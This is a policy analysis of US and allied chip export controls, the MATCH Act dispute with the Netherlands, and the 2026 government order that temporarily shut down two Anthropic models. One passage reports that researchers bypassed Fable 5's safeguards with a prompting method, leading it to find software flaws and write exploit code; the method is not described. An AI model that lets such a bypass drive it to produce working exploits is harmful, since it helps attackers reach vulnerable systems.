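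At the summit, the United States promised South Korea a greater say in nuclear planning in return for South Korea reaffirming that it would not build nuclear weapons. If South Korea's fear of abandonment gave Washington leverage that spring, Washington seems to have used it to secure this pledge, since nuclear weapons mattered more to it than memory chips.

### Washington's own sales to China

Allies judge the controls partly by what the United States itself sells to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip there. By August the administration was willing to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, with the US government taking 25 percent.

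The Commerce Department put this into its rules in January 2026. It would now decide licence applications for chips of this class case by case, instead of presuming refusal. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, the seller had to check its customers, and shipments to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

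American chip sales to China reduce what an ally gains from the controls (*c* in the earlier model). If Chinese developers can buy H200s, a Dutch refusal to sell a lithography machine does less to hold back Chinese AI, at least for the next few years, but costs ASML as much as before.

A reasonable defence of selling chips while blocking tools follows the reasoning of the Bucy Report. A lithography machine can help produce chips for decades, long after today's chips are obsolete. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology.

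According to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese companies to develop their own tools faster. Washington accepts almost the same argument for Nvidia's chips but rejects it for ASML's tools. The difference between chips and tools might justify this, but the policy also leaves the largest American seller with a Chinese market while Dutch and Japanese sellers lose theirs. American toolmakers lose theirs too, though Europeans mention this less often.

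So far, any damage to allied compliance is hard to see. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan appears to have repealed its controls after the H20 reversal or the H200 decision. Dutch objections in late 2026 were mainly about sovereignty and harm to industry, with little reported mention of Nvidia. American sales of these chips to China may have made it easier for allies to refuse new requests, but there is no good evidence that the sales caused any ally to abandon an existing commitment.

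*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes three bipartisan bills in Congress that would tighten controls while the administration was loosening some of them. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales to China, the Chip Security Act would make companies track their AI chips abroad, and the MATCH Act is aimed at allies.

### How the MATCH Act would test allies

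Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in the U.S. Senate in April 2026, with one Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The Commerce and State departments would carry it out in stages.

Within 60 days of the act becoming law, they would list the equipment and Chinese factories it covers. They would start negotiating with each "allied supplier country", meaning any country that makes the listed equipment and is not itself a target. At 90 days, they would brief Congress on the talks' progress and on any "positive incentives" that might help.

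At 150 days they would have to certify, for each country, either that it has adopted controls with the same practical effect as the American ones, or that it has not, diplomacy has failed, and further delay would materially undermine American security. In the second case, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to that country's equipment. It could claim authority over the machines directly or restrict the American components inside them. Component restrictions could affect ASML because its subsidiary in San Diego makes light sources for its machines.

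Under these requirements, an ally would have to refuse licences for covered equipment going anywhere in China, and for almost anything going to the covered factories. Those factories include the plants of Huawei, SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and every Chinese toolmaker. Servicing includes repairs, remote software updates and staff training. A foreign-made product comes under American controls if it has any American content or contains a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, which would cover nearly all modern machinery.

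The Senate bill covers all immersion lithography machines and several kinds of etching and deposition tools. It also covers other equipment if China cannot make enough comparable equipment to meet 75 percent of demand from the target countries. This is a sensible way to decide what to control, and COCOM used a similar test for goods in short supply. But the bill seems to apply the test only as of the day it becomes law, so a tool could remain under control after Chinese companies had learned to make it.

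The bill includes an exemption similar to the Korean and Taiwanese waivers. Its countrywide ban would not apply to existing factories in China owned by companies based outside the target countries. The exemption would cover Samsung's and SK Hynix's existing plants but not new ones. But the Commerce Department would keep its existing powers, so the companies might still need yearly approvals.

The House version is less strict in several respects. The table compares the Senate bill with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which Representative Michael Baumgartner offered in committee.

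| | Senate bill | House committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allied controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Once, by up to 90 days | Once, by up to 60 days |
| Longest time before controls extend | 240 days | 300 days |
| Licence applications | Refuse them | Presume refusal |
| Immersion lithography | All machines covered by name | Agencies decide what is a key chokepoint |
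| Expiry | None | After five years |

If the administration extends the deadline, both versions require it to explain what it has done to prevent stockpiling. The concern is reasonable because the House version's 300 days would be about as long as the gap in 2022 and 2023, and this time Chinese buyers would know the date in advance.

#### How much discretion is left

The MATCH Act gives presidents much less room to avoid a dispute with an ally than the Battle Act did. The Battle Act let them waive the penalty for the most common breaches, while the MATCH Act allows only a delay, and only if the ally is already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards equivalent controls.

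The bill still leaves officials some discretion. They would decide whether an ally's rules had "the same practical effect" as American ones, much as officials in 1953 decided what the Indian government had known about a shipment of thorium. The Senate text extends the controls only if officials certify that the ally has failed to comply. An administration that made no certification would be breaking the law, but it is unclear whether the controls would then extend automatically. The House version extends the controls unless the agencies certify that every supplier has complied, but only to allies that the agencies have put on a list.

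The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that if the act passed, "our message to the US administration will be to not enforce it" (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

The Senate bill would penalise an ally over its export rules by imposing American control on the ally's companies, but it would not make the ally's defence depend on those rules. Reagan used the same instrument against the Siberian pipeline in 1982, but this time Congress would write the penalty and its date into law beforehand, which would make the threat more believable and a quiet retreat harder.

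### The sponsors' case and the European reply

The MATCH Act's sponsors want to close gaps in the current controls that let China buy "chokepoint" equipment it cannot build, whether from the United States or its partners, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026). They also argue that the current arrangement is unfair because sales by foreign toolmakers put American ones at a disadvantage, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, which names ASML, Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets.

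The fairness argument is stronger than it may sound to the Dutch government. American companies have given up Chinese customers since 2022, and some of that business went to competitors in allied countries. If the United States had to relax its controls to be fair to its companies, China would get more chipmaking tools from all suppliers.

The Dutch government has kept all of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China and has tightened its rules several times since 2023. It does not dispute that some machines should stay out of China, but it objects to other countries making that decision for it. A foreign ministry spokesperson told POLITICO that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reports. Sjoerdsma said the bill went "way too far" and that the Netherlands would not "simply be told what to do".

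The MATCH Act could also reduce ASML's sales. China's share of the company's revenue had already fallen to about a fifth by December 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. JPMorgan expects a smaller loss, about 10 percent of ASML's forecast revenue for 2028, according to Yeh's Chinese-language report *US Congress Pushes MATCH Act* (2026). The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because the $9 billion is an upper limit.

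Sjoerdsma raised the dispute at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Netherlands, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in showing the allies divided, but it was relaying POLITICO's reporting. Germany has a direct stake because the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with essential parts.

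The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that European controls were effective, with "no leakage". Even if he is right about leakage, that does not address the sponsors' point, because ASML could lawfully sell SMIC many of the deep ultraviolet machines it uses. The two sides disagree mainly about which sales should be legal, as COCOM's members did in 1954 and 1957.

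Šefčovič offered to deepen coordination with Washington on an equal footing. The sponsors could reply that Washington has been coordinating since 2022 and the gaps remain. The Senate bill calls a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment", so both sides say they want one, but they differ over what should happen if talks fail.

European governments have also had trouble finding someone to bargain with. A senior European official said the White House described the bill as an initiative of Congress when asked about it, according to Yeh. That may be accurate, but it lets the administration benefit from the threat without having to defend it, and it leaves allies unsure whether they would get anything in return for a concession to the administration.

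Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon face the same rules, yet the reported protests have come mostly from Europe. Japan has more reason to fear China, and in 2026 it was asking for American help with Chinese export curbs. It may also prefer to lobby in private.

### The bill's route through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026, according to the conservative think tank American Compass. In June Baumgartner proposed adding it to the House's annual defence bill. The proposed amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), kept the 240-day deadline and required the agencies to consult allies when choosing which equipment to control.

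In July, senators planned to include all three chip bills in a package of changes to the Senate defence bill. American Compass calls that package's version of the MATCH Act stronger than the one the House committee had passed. Press accounts from November and December report a 150-day deadline for allies, which matches the Senate text.

Putting the act in a defence bill is a way to get it passed. This resembles issue linkage, but it does not connect Dutch export policy to the defence of the Netherlands. Congress has approved a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and a president who vetoed it to spare ASML would also block that year's military policy. Sjoerdsma therefore made separating the act from the defence bill his main priority, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026).

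He seemed to be losing in early December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three measures in the defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months, but H200 licences could continue, so Congress would hold allies to a stricter standard on chipmaking tools than it set for Nvidia on chips.

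A few days later the outcome was less certain. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the MATCH Act too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week for two days of talks. Gallego still expected enough support to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and a controversy over Nvidia and possible chip smuggling had made the issue more urgent. A delay would give the Dutch time to negotiate, but the demand would remain.

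### Whether to build a new COCOM

Some specialists want to replace these improvised arrangements with a formal one. In *COCOM's Daughter?*, Wolf and Weinstein (2022) proposed a new export-control regime among democracies that hold critical technology, because they thought existing bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement were too limited in purpose. Kevin Wolf had run export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama. More than 30 governments had just coordinated their export controls against Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, which was an encouraging sign for the proposal.

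Lind and Mastanduno (2025) argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that a new COCOM would be a mistake because it would force allies to choose publicly between the United States and China, which several of them have worked hard to avoid. It would also tend to widen the controls because of officials' "better safe than sorry" attitude.

The events of 2026 weaken the first objection. The MATCH Act would force the same choice on allies, with a deadline and without giving them a seat or a vote. The Netherlands had avoided an open break with Washington through three years of informal coordination, until a proposal for unilateral enforcement caused one. If allies will have to choose anyway, many would presumably rather help write the rules.

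Joining a formal body could still be more dangerous for some allies. China's treatment of Japan shows how it can retaliate against a country that offends it, and a treaty aimed at China would be harder to play down than a technical licensing rule that names no country. COCOM's founders kept it secret for a similar reason. A new regime would have to be very discreet, or its controls would have to apply on paper to all destinations, as the Dutch and Japanese controls do now.

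The second objection is only partly right. Controls have widened since 2022 without any formal regime, mostly at Washington's initiative. They began with a few classes of chips and tools, and a bill, the MATCH Act, would extend them to nearly everything that China cannot make. COCOM's unanimity rule held back some American proposals, so a new regime with the same rule might keep the list of controlled items shorter than the MATCH Act would. The rule could also make the list hard to shorten later, unless items expired automatically.

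Wolf and Weinstein's proposal would also require the United States to accept limits, a problem often overlooked in arguments about allied reluctance. If members could vote on one another's exceptions, as in COCOM, the Dutch and Japanese governments would have had a vote on H200 exports. It is hard to imagine the Trump administration asking for their permission, or Congress giving allies a veto over American controls.

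A regime that bound only the allies would amount to the MATCH Act with an added secretariat. A narrower agreement seems more realistic, perhaps among the five governments that control the main steps in chipmaking. It would cover a short list of machines and their servicing, and take effect on the same date for everyone. This would address the gaps that mattered most in 2023, but the Dutch would have to accept tighter rules on servicing, and the US government would have to accept that some machines will still be sold.

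## Access to AI models and chips as an alliance benefit

The MATCH Act would press allies by taking decisions away from them. The United States can also offer them access to AI chips and models, because American companies design the leading chips and train the strongest models. In January 2025 the Biden administration offered allies this access in its export rules. The Trump administration dropped those rules in favour of separate deals, and in June 2026 it issued an order that led to the worldwide shutdown of two leading models within hours.

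### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion a few days before Biden left office. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the framework divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners got preferential access to advanced chips. Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, could get almost none, and all other countries faced a cap on the computing power they could import.

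For a middle-tier country, the cap was about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A government could double it by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips didn't count towards the cap.

A cloud company based in a top-tier country could also get a general authorisation to build data centres abroad if it met American standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff screening. In effect, Washington was offering chips in exchange for security measures. The company had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. The framework also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

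An American defence treaty did not guarantee a place in the top tier, which included only 12 of the other 31 NATO members. The 19 in the middle tier included the three Baltic states and Poland, which spent a larger share of its economy on defence than any other member. The top tier also included Ireland, which is neutral; New Zealand, whose guarantee the United States had suspended in 1986; and Taiwan, which has no defence treaty with the United States. Officials seem to have ranked countries by how well they expected each one to keep chips and weights from China, as they had with the licensing privileges of the 1980s.

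Middle-tier allies objected strongly. In May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The formal repeal may have been delayed, as the law firm Mayer Brown still described the rule in June 2026 as subject to a policy of non-enforcement.

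Woodward and Rogoyski report that no successor framework followed. Washington has instead negotiated country by country. The United Arab Emirates got a framework for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus, and in return accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. This is the clearest case of Washington using access to chips to get the conduct it wanted, and it involved a country that is not a treaty ally.

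### Technology Prosperity Deals and Pax Silica

The United States has signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea. These frameworks for cooperation on critical and emerging technology express intentions about research, standards and investment. Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, considers much of their text boilerplate. All three countries already had defence treaties with the United States, and the deals do not add to those treaties or attach conditions to them.

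The British deal was conditional on progress in unrelated trade talks, which let the United States suspend it as a punishment, Merchant notes. Washington paused it in December 2025 during a dispute over food standards and British taxes on technology companies. While Washington withholds a benefit over trade, it cannot also use that benefit to reward an ally for controlling chips.

Pax Silica is a wider group that the United States launched in December 2025 to counter Chinese AI by building secure supply chains for chips and advanced manufacturing. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel, and India joined in February 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. The founding declaration is a political statement with no binding obligations or promise of defence. India and Israel have no defence treaty with the United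 States, so membership does not depend on one.

The closest thing to a package that included defence came from a White House meeting in October 2025 between President Trump and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese. They committed to develop a Technology Prosperity Deal, agreed a framework on critical minerals, and reaffirmed cooperation under AUKUS, the partnership through which Australia is to get nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and Britain. Merchant infers that Australia was included in technology talks because of its value in supply chains and defence.

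That may be right, but leaders often announce everything they have at a summit, and no published condition connected the three parts. The technology deal was still unfinished by August 2026, and it would probably have moved faster if Washington had been using AUKUS to get Australian concessions on AI, or AI to get minerals.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, for finding and repairing software flaws.

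Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive barring foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, whether they were abroad or in the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

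The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later learned that officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration.

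Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. Tech Policy Press also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. If the report is right, the order would look less arbitrary, though requiring a licence for every Canadian and Japanese user would still be a very broad response.

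| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department required licences for foreign users, and Anthropic shut down both models |
| 26 June | The department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdrew the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

The trusted partners of 26 June were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Their foreign employees could also use Mythos 5. On the same day, OpenAI said it would release GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners, at the administration's request, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

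When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5. The EU had negotiated access for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, only weeks earlier, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Allied defenders therefore had to wait longer than American ones for the stronger model.

The letter that ended the controls cited Anthropic's promises to the US government, including promises to report security risks and work with officials on future releases. The Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed, Cyber Security News (2026) reports.

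#### The legal basis

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds for it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also allow the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

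Both grounds were open to challenge. A user of Fable 5 sends a question to a computer in a data centre and gets an answer back, without receiving the model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that this kind of remote access to software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had it. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

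According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that is-informed letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The officials who manage American alliances therefore had no guaranteed chance to object before Washington cut allies off.

The AI executive order Trump signed on 2 June sets up only a voluntary system, in which developers can show the government their models up to 30 days before release. Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun deciding who could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases.

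### How the allies reacted

The leaders of the Group of Seven met in Evian, France, three days after the shutdown. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had already said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they failed to "build out and diversify". He added that having only one option was never a good idea (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

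President Macron said that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for "intensive co-ordination" with Washington because the technology should be available to all countries, according to The National (2026).

The leaders discussed a scheme under which "trusted partners", either countries or companies, could use advanced American models despite the restrictions. Macron expected progress within weeks. Access returned within weeks, but reportedly because of Anthropic's promises to the US government rather than an agreement with allies.

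Other politicians concluded that they needed their own AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that if others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, treated AI capability as a central question of national defence, Nolan reports.

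More than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. The German Marshall Fund nevertheless found that trust between European and American cybersecurity specialists had survived, thanks to years of working together. The restrictions mainly damaged confidence in American suppliers.

### What the five countries promised in August

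The interior and security ministers of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. Australia's minister, Tony Burke, said AI's growing capacity to cause harm had dominated the talks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Five Eyes Nations Discuss AI To Combat Terrorism, Organised Crime*.

In the communiqué, published by the Australian Department of Home Affairs as *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), ministers committed to working more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models", for innovation and cybersecurity. They also "discussed" which characteristics of a model might require extra attention from governments, but did not agree on a list or a procedure. They compared lessons from national exercises that simulated AI emergencies.

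Even the commitment on access is modest. It does not define "timely", exempt the four allies from American export controls or require Washington to warn them before imposing them. The United States could have issued the June order without breaking the commitment.

Within a month, the White House wanted to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, "because they're American companies", according to a 25 September report, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). About two weeks later, the administration reversed its request that developers not share unreleased models with the institute, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited the Telegraph. Britain is among America's closest intelligence partners and its work could benefit American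 users, yet its access changed twice in a few weeks.

### Strong leverage that encourages hedging

Like the lesser punishments discussed earlier, cutting off an ally's access to AI models is a much more believable threat than withdrawing a security guarantee. It also works faster than a ban on chip sales. Chips already in a Dutch data centre would keep working after a ban, whereas a cutoff would stop Dutch users from using models that run on American servers.

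The June order shows that Washington has this power, but not that it would use it to change allied policy. No ally had done anything to provoke it, and Washington asked none of them for a concession. American customers also lost the models, so a similar order meant to punish the Netherlands over lithography machines would cut off Americans too. If developers learn to verify their customers' nationality or location, narrower bans will be possible.

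The same speed gives allies a reason to reduce their dependence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing American models for a year would cost an ally 100, and that a domestic fallback would prevent 60 of that loss and cost 6 a year. The fallback is worth buying if the ally thinks the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 10 percent, because 10 percent of 60 is 6.

An ally that has bought the fallback would lose only 40 in a cut-off, so it would no longer concede something worth 50 to keep access. Threats that raise an ally's estimate of the chance of a cut-off from 5 percent to 15 may win a concession now but make the next one harder to get. An unexplained shutdown has the same effect on the estimate but wins no concession.

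Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, although most of the countries paying for it were American allies. Galileo is the relevant case because Russia, which revived its system, and China, which built one, were rivals and would probably have wanted their own anyway.

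European governments built their own version of America's GPS without leaving NATO, and their citizens still use GPS. Hedging against the loss of a benefit therefore does not have to weaken the alliance. But a working navigation system stays useful for decades, while a country that trained a competitive AI model this year would soon have to train a better one to keep up.

Most sovereign AI programmes, through which countries try to control their own AI, still depend on the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that about 70 percent of the projects in an index by the Center for a New American Security involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts of power, while a cluster for training a frontier model needs 25 to 35 times as much.

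The EU had announced its own package on 3 June, nine days before the shutdown. It aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and envisages €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the European Commission had not decided how to finance it. Only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. Nolan quotes the economist Cristina Caffarra, who represents advocates of European technology, calling the package "very feeble".

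### Managed dependence or layers of backup

Merchant argues that Australia cannot escape its dependence on American AI and should manage it. Building frontier models would cost far too much, and even an Australian-owned data centre in Australia would need American-designed chips. Merchant says Australia should seek access to the same models that American users have and a reliable supply of computing power at home for sensitive work.

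Under Merchant's proposal, Australia would negotiate for access to American AI models and computing capacity at three levels. A Technology Prosperity Deal would exempt Australia from American export controls on models, agreements with developers would cover prompt access to new releases, and American cloud companies would guarantee capacity in return for good conditions for their data centres. The exemption has a useful precedent in AUKUS, under which Washington certified that Australia's export controls were comparable to its own, making Australia eligible for defence trade without licences.

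Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate guaranteed access, with published criteria and advance consultation, but they think governments should prepare in case the guarantee fails.

| | Merchant | Woodward and Rogoyski |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection | Make Australia too useful for Washington to cut off | Keep essential services running after a cut-off |
| Suppliers | American | At least two, preferably from different producer countries, plus an open-weight model |
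| Computing power at home | Mostly American-owned | Enough under national control for sensitive work |
| What the ally contributes | Minerals, data-centre sites and security testing | Strengths in the supply chain, pooled with other countries where possible |

Minerals are the bargaining asset Merchant discusses in most detail. China produces about 98 percent of the world's gallium, which chipmakers need. A planned plant at Wagerup in Western Australia could provide 32 percent of the supply mined and refined outside China by 2028–29, and a second at Pinjarra would raise this to 55 percent. Both projections assume everything opens on time and runs at full capacity.

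Washington's reversal on Nvidia's H20 chip suggests that minerals can influence its decisions. But China got that result by withholding its minerals, and Merchant thinks a close ally like Australia should never threaten to do this. Australia's "cooperative leverage" would have to come from being trusted and hard to replace. That has worked in defence, where Australia hosts American forces and has access to submarine technology, but it is less clear whether it works for AI.

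The June order also raises a more practical problem for Merchant's strategy, because close ties can protect Australia only if somebody in Washington considers them before acting. A single department issued that worldwide order without a formal review by the departments responsible for diplomacy and defence. An exemption written into the export rules would protect Australia better than general goodwill, because officials would have to remove it deliberately.

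Backup AI capacity is relatively cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic computing for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than ten million. They recommend regularly testing whether important systems can switch to the backup. A backup would not give a country the best models, but it would have kept hospitals and power companies from losing AI services altogether in June.

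Most allies should probably arrange the backup first, since they can buy it without anyone's permission and it would also help in a commercial failure or a technical fault. Merchant's agreements matter more for the strongest models, which have no substitute. Australia could do both, and having a backup would strengthen its negotiating position.

### Whether Chinese open-weight models are an alternative

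Several commentators expected the June order to push customers towards Chinese suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries may switch from American AI, probably to Chinese products. CEPA, another Washington think tank, points out that no government can suddenly ban the use of an open model. Anyone who has downloaded its weights can keep running it.

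The best test case is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The British and American government institutes that evaluate AI jointly tested its cyber abilities, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Running any code of the attacker's choice, in 41 tasks on real browser-engine flaws | 0 | About 20 |
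| Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 is clearly weaker at the tasks that made Mythos valuable to defenders. But the testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. With its safeguards on, Fable 5 declines many cybersecurity requests, so for a Polish or Canadian company the gap between it and Kimi K3 may be much smaller than in the tests. In Anthropic's own tests, an older Kimi model could also find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report.

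The alternative is more realistic for less specialised work, such as checking logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first, which often does not require the strongest model. The German Marshall Fund mentions reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. An ally that lost access for a few weeks could manage with one of these models, but over several years it would fall behind unless it kept getting new versions.

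Beijing could cut off those new versions by stopping Chinese companies from publishing their best models, as it has restricted rare earths. A government in a dispute with China, such as Japan, would be unwise to count on the next release. It could keep using the weights it had already stored, which makes downloaded models a better hedge than minerals bought from a Chinese supplier, but those weights would become outdated. Merchant rules out Chinese AI for Australia's most important security and economic uses.

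The United States could also restrict Chinese open-weight models, and was reportedly considering this in July. A group representing 179 technology founders and companies opposed restrictions, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others signed a separate statement defending open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington. If restrictions reached allied companies, U.S. decisions could cut them off from both their American supplier and the Chinese fallback.

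So far, the allied politicians quoted after the shutdown have mostly called for European models or pooled computing power rather than a switch to Chinese models. They usually name France's Mistral, which trails the leading American developers. A company that wants an open model close to the frontier will often find that it is Chinese.

Running such a model also requires many AI chips. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes and would fit on an ordinary hard drive, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run the model. An ally that wants protection from another June order therefore has to buy the chips beforehand, and the leading ones are American designs subject to American export rules.

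## Whether AI safety rules can be part of the bargain

COCOM's members agreed not to sell certain goods to an enemy. AI safety rules, such as testing models before release or limiting training, would instead require governments to restrain their own developers, and the United States has more frontier developers than all its allies combined.

When the Netherlands refuses to let China buy a lithography machine, ASML loses the sale and the whole alliance benefits from a weaker rival. Safety rules distribute the burdens and benefits differently. If France makes a developer check whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, the check protects French people, among others, so France has some reason to require it whatever its allies do. But a stolen or dangerous model could hurt people anywhere, and a government that counts only the harm at home will probably make its rules too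 weak. Testing also takes time, which a competitor in another member country can use to win customers. A member that cheats on safety rules can therefore gain an advantage over its allies, whereas cheating on export controls helps the alliance's rival.

Cheating on safety rules is also harder to detect than cheating on export controls. An illegal export crosses a border and needs a foreign buyer, a carrier and usually a false document. A company that skips a test, or trains a bigger model than it declared, can do so in its own buildings with chips it bought legally. Its government may not know, or, if the company is the country's only serious AI developer, may prefer not to find out. Other members would have to inspect the company's systems to check, and those systems also contain its trade secrets.

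An ally might follow the rules for fear of losing American protection, but that fear cannot motivate the United States, which no other country protects. Allies would need other leverage to hold Washington to its side of the agreement, such as control over ASML's machines, South Korean memory chips or access to the European market.

### Allies that gave up nuclear weapons

The closest precedent for offering allies protection in return for self-restraint is the American effort to stop them from building nuclear weapons. As with AI safety rules, the allies had to give up something they could have done at home, and someone had to verify that they had given it up.

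#### West Germany

In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer later hinted that this promise would bind his country only while circumstances stayed the same. Britain had nuclear weapons, France was getting them, and Adenauer did not want West Germany to be a second-class member of NATO. He also doubted that American troops would stay, and in 1956 he wrote that they would leave within four years.

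Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that a security guarantee may not be enough to stop an ally in this position. The protector may also have to threaten to abandon the ally militarily, while promising to keep protecting it if it complies. In Gerzhoy's theory, the threat works if the ally depends heavily on the protector's forces, as West Germany did.

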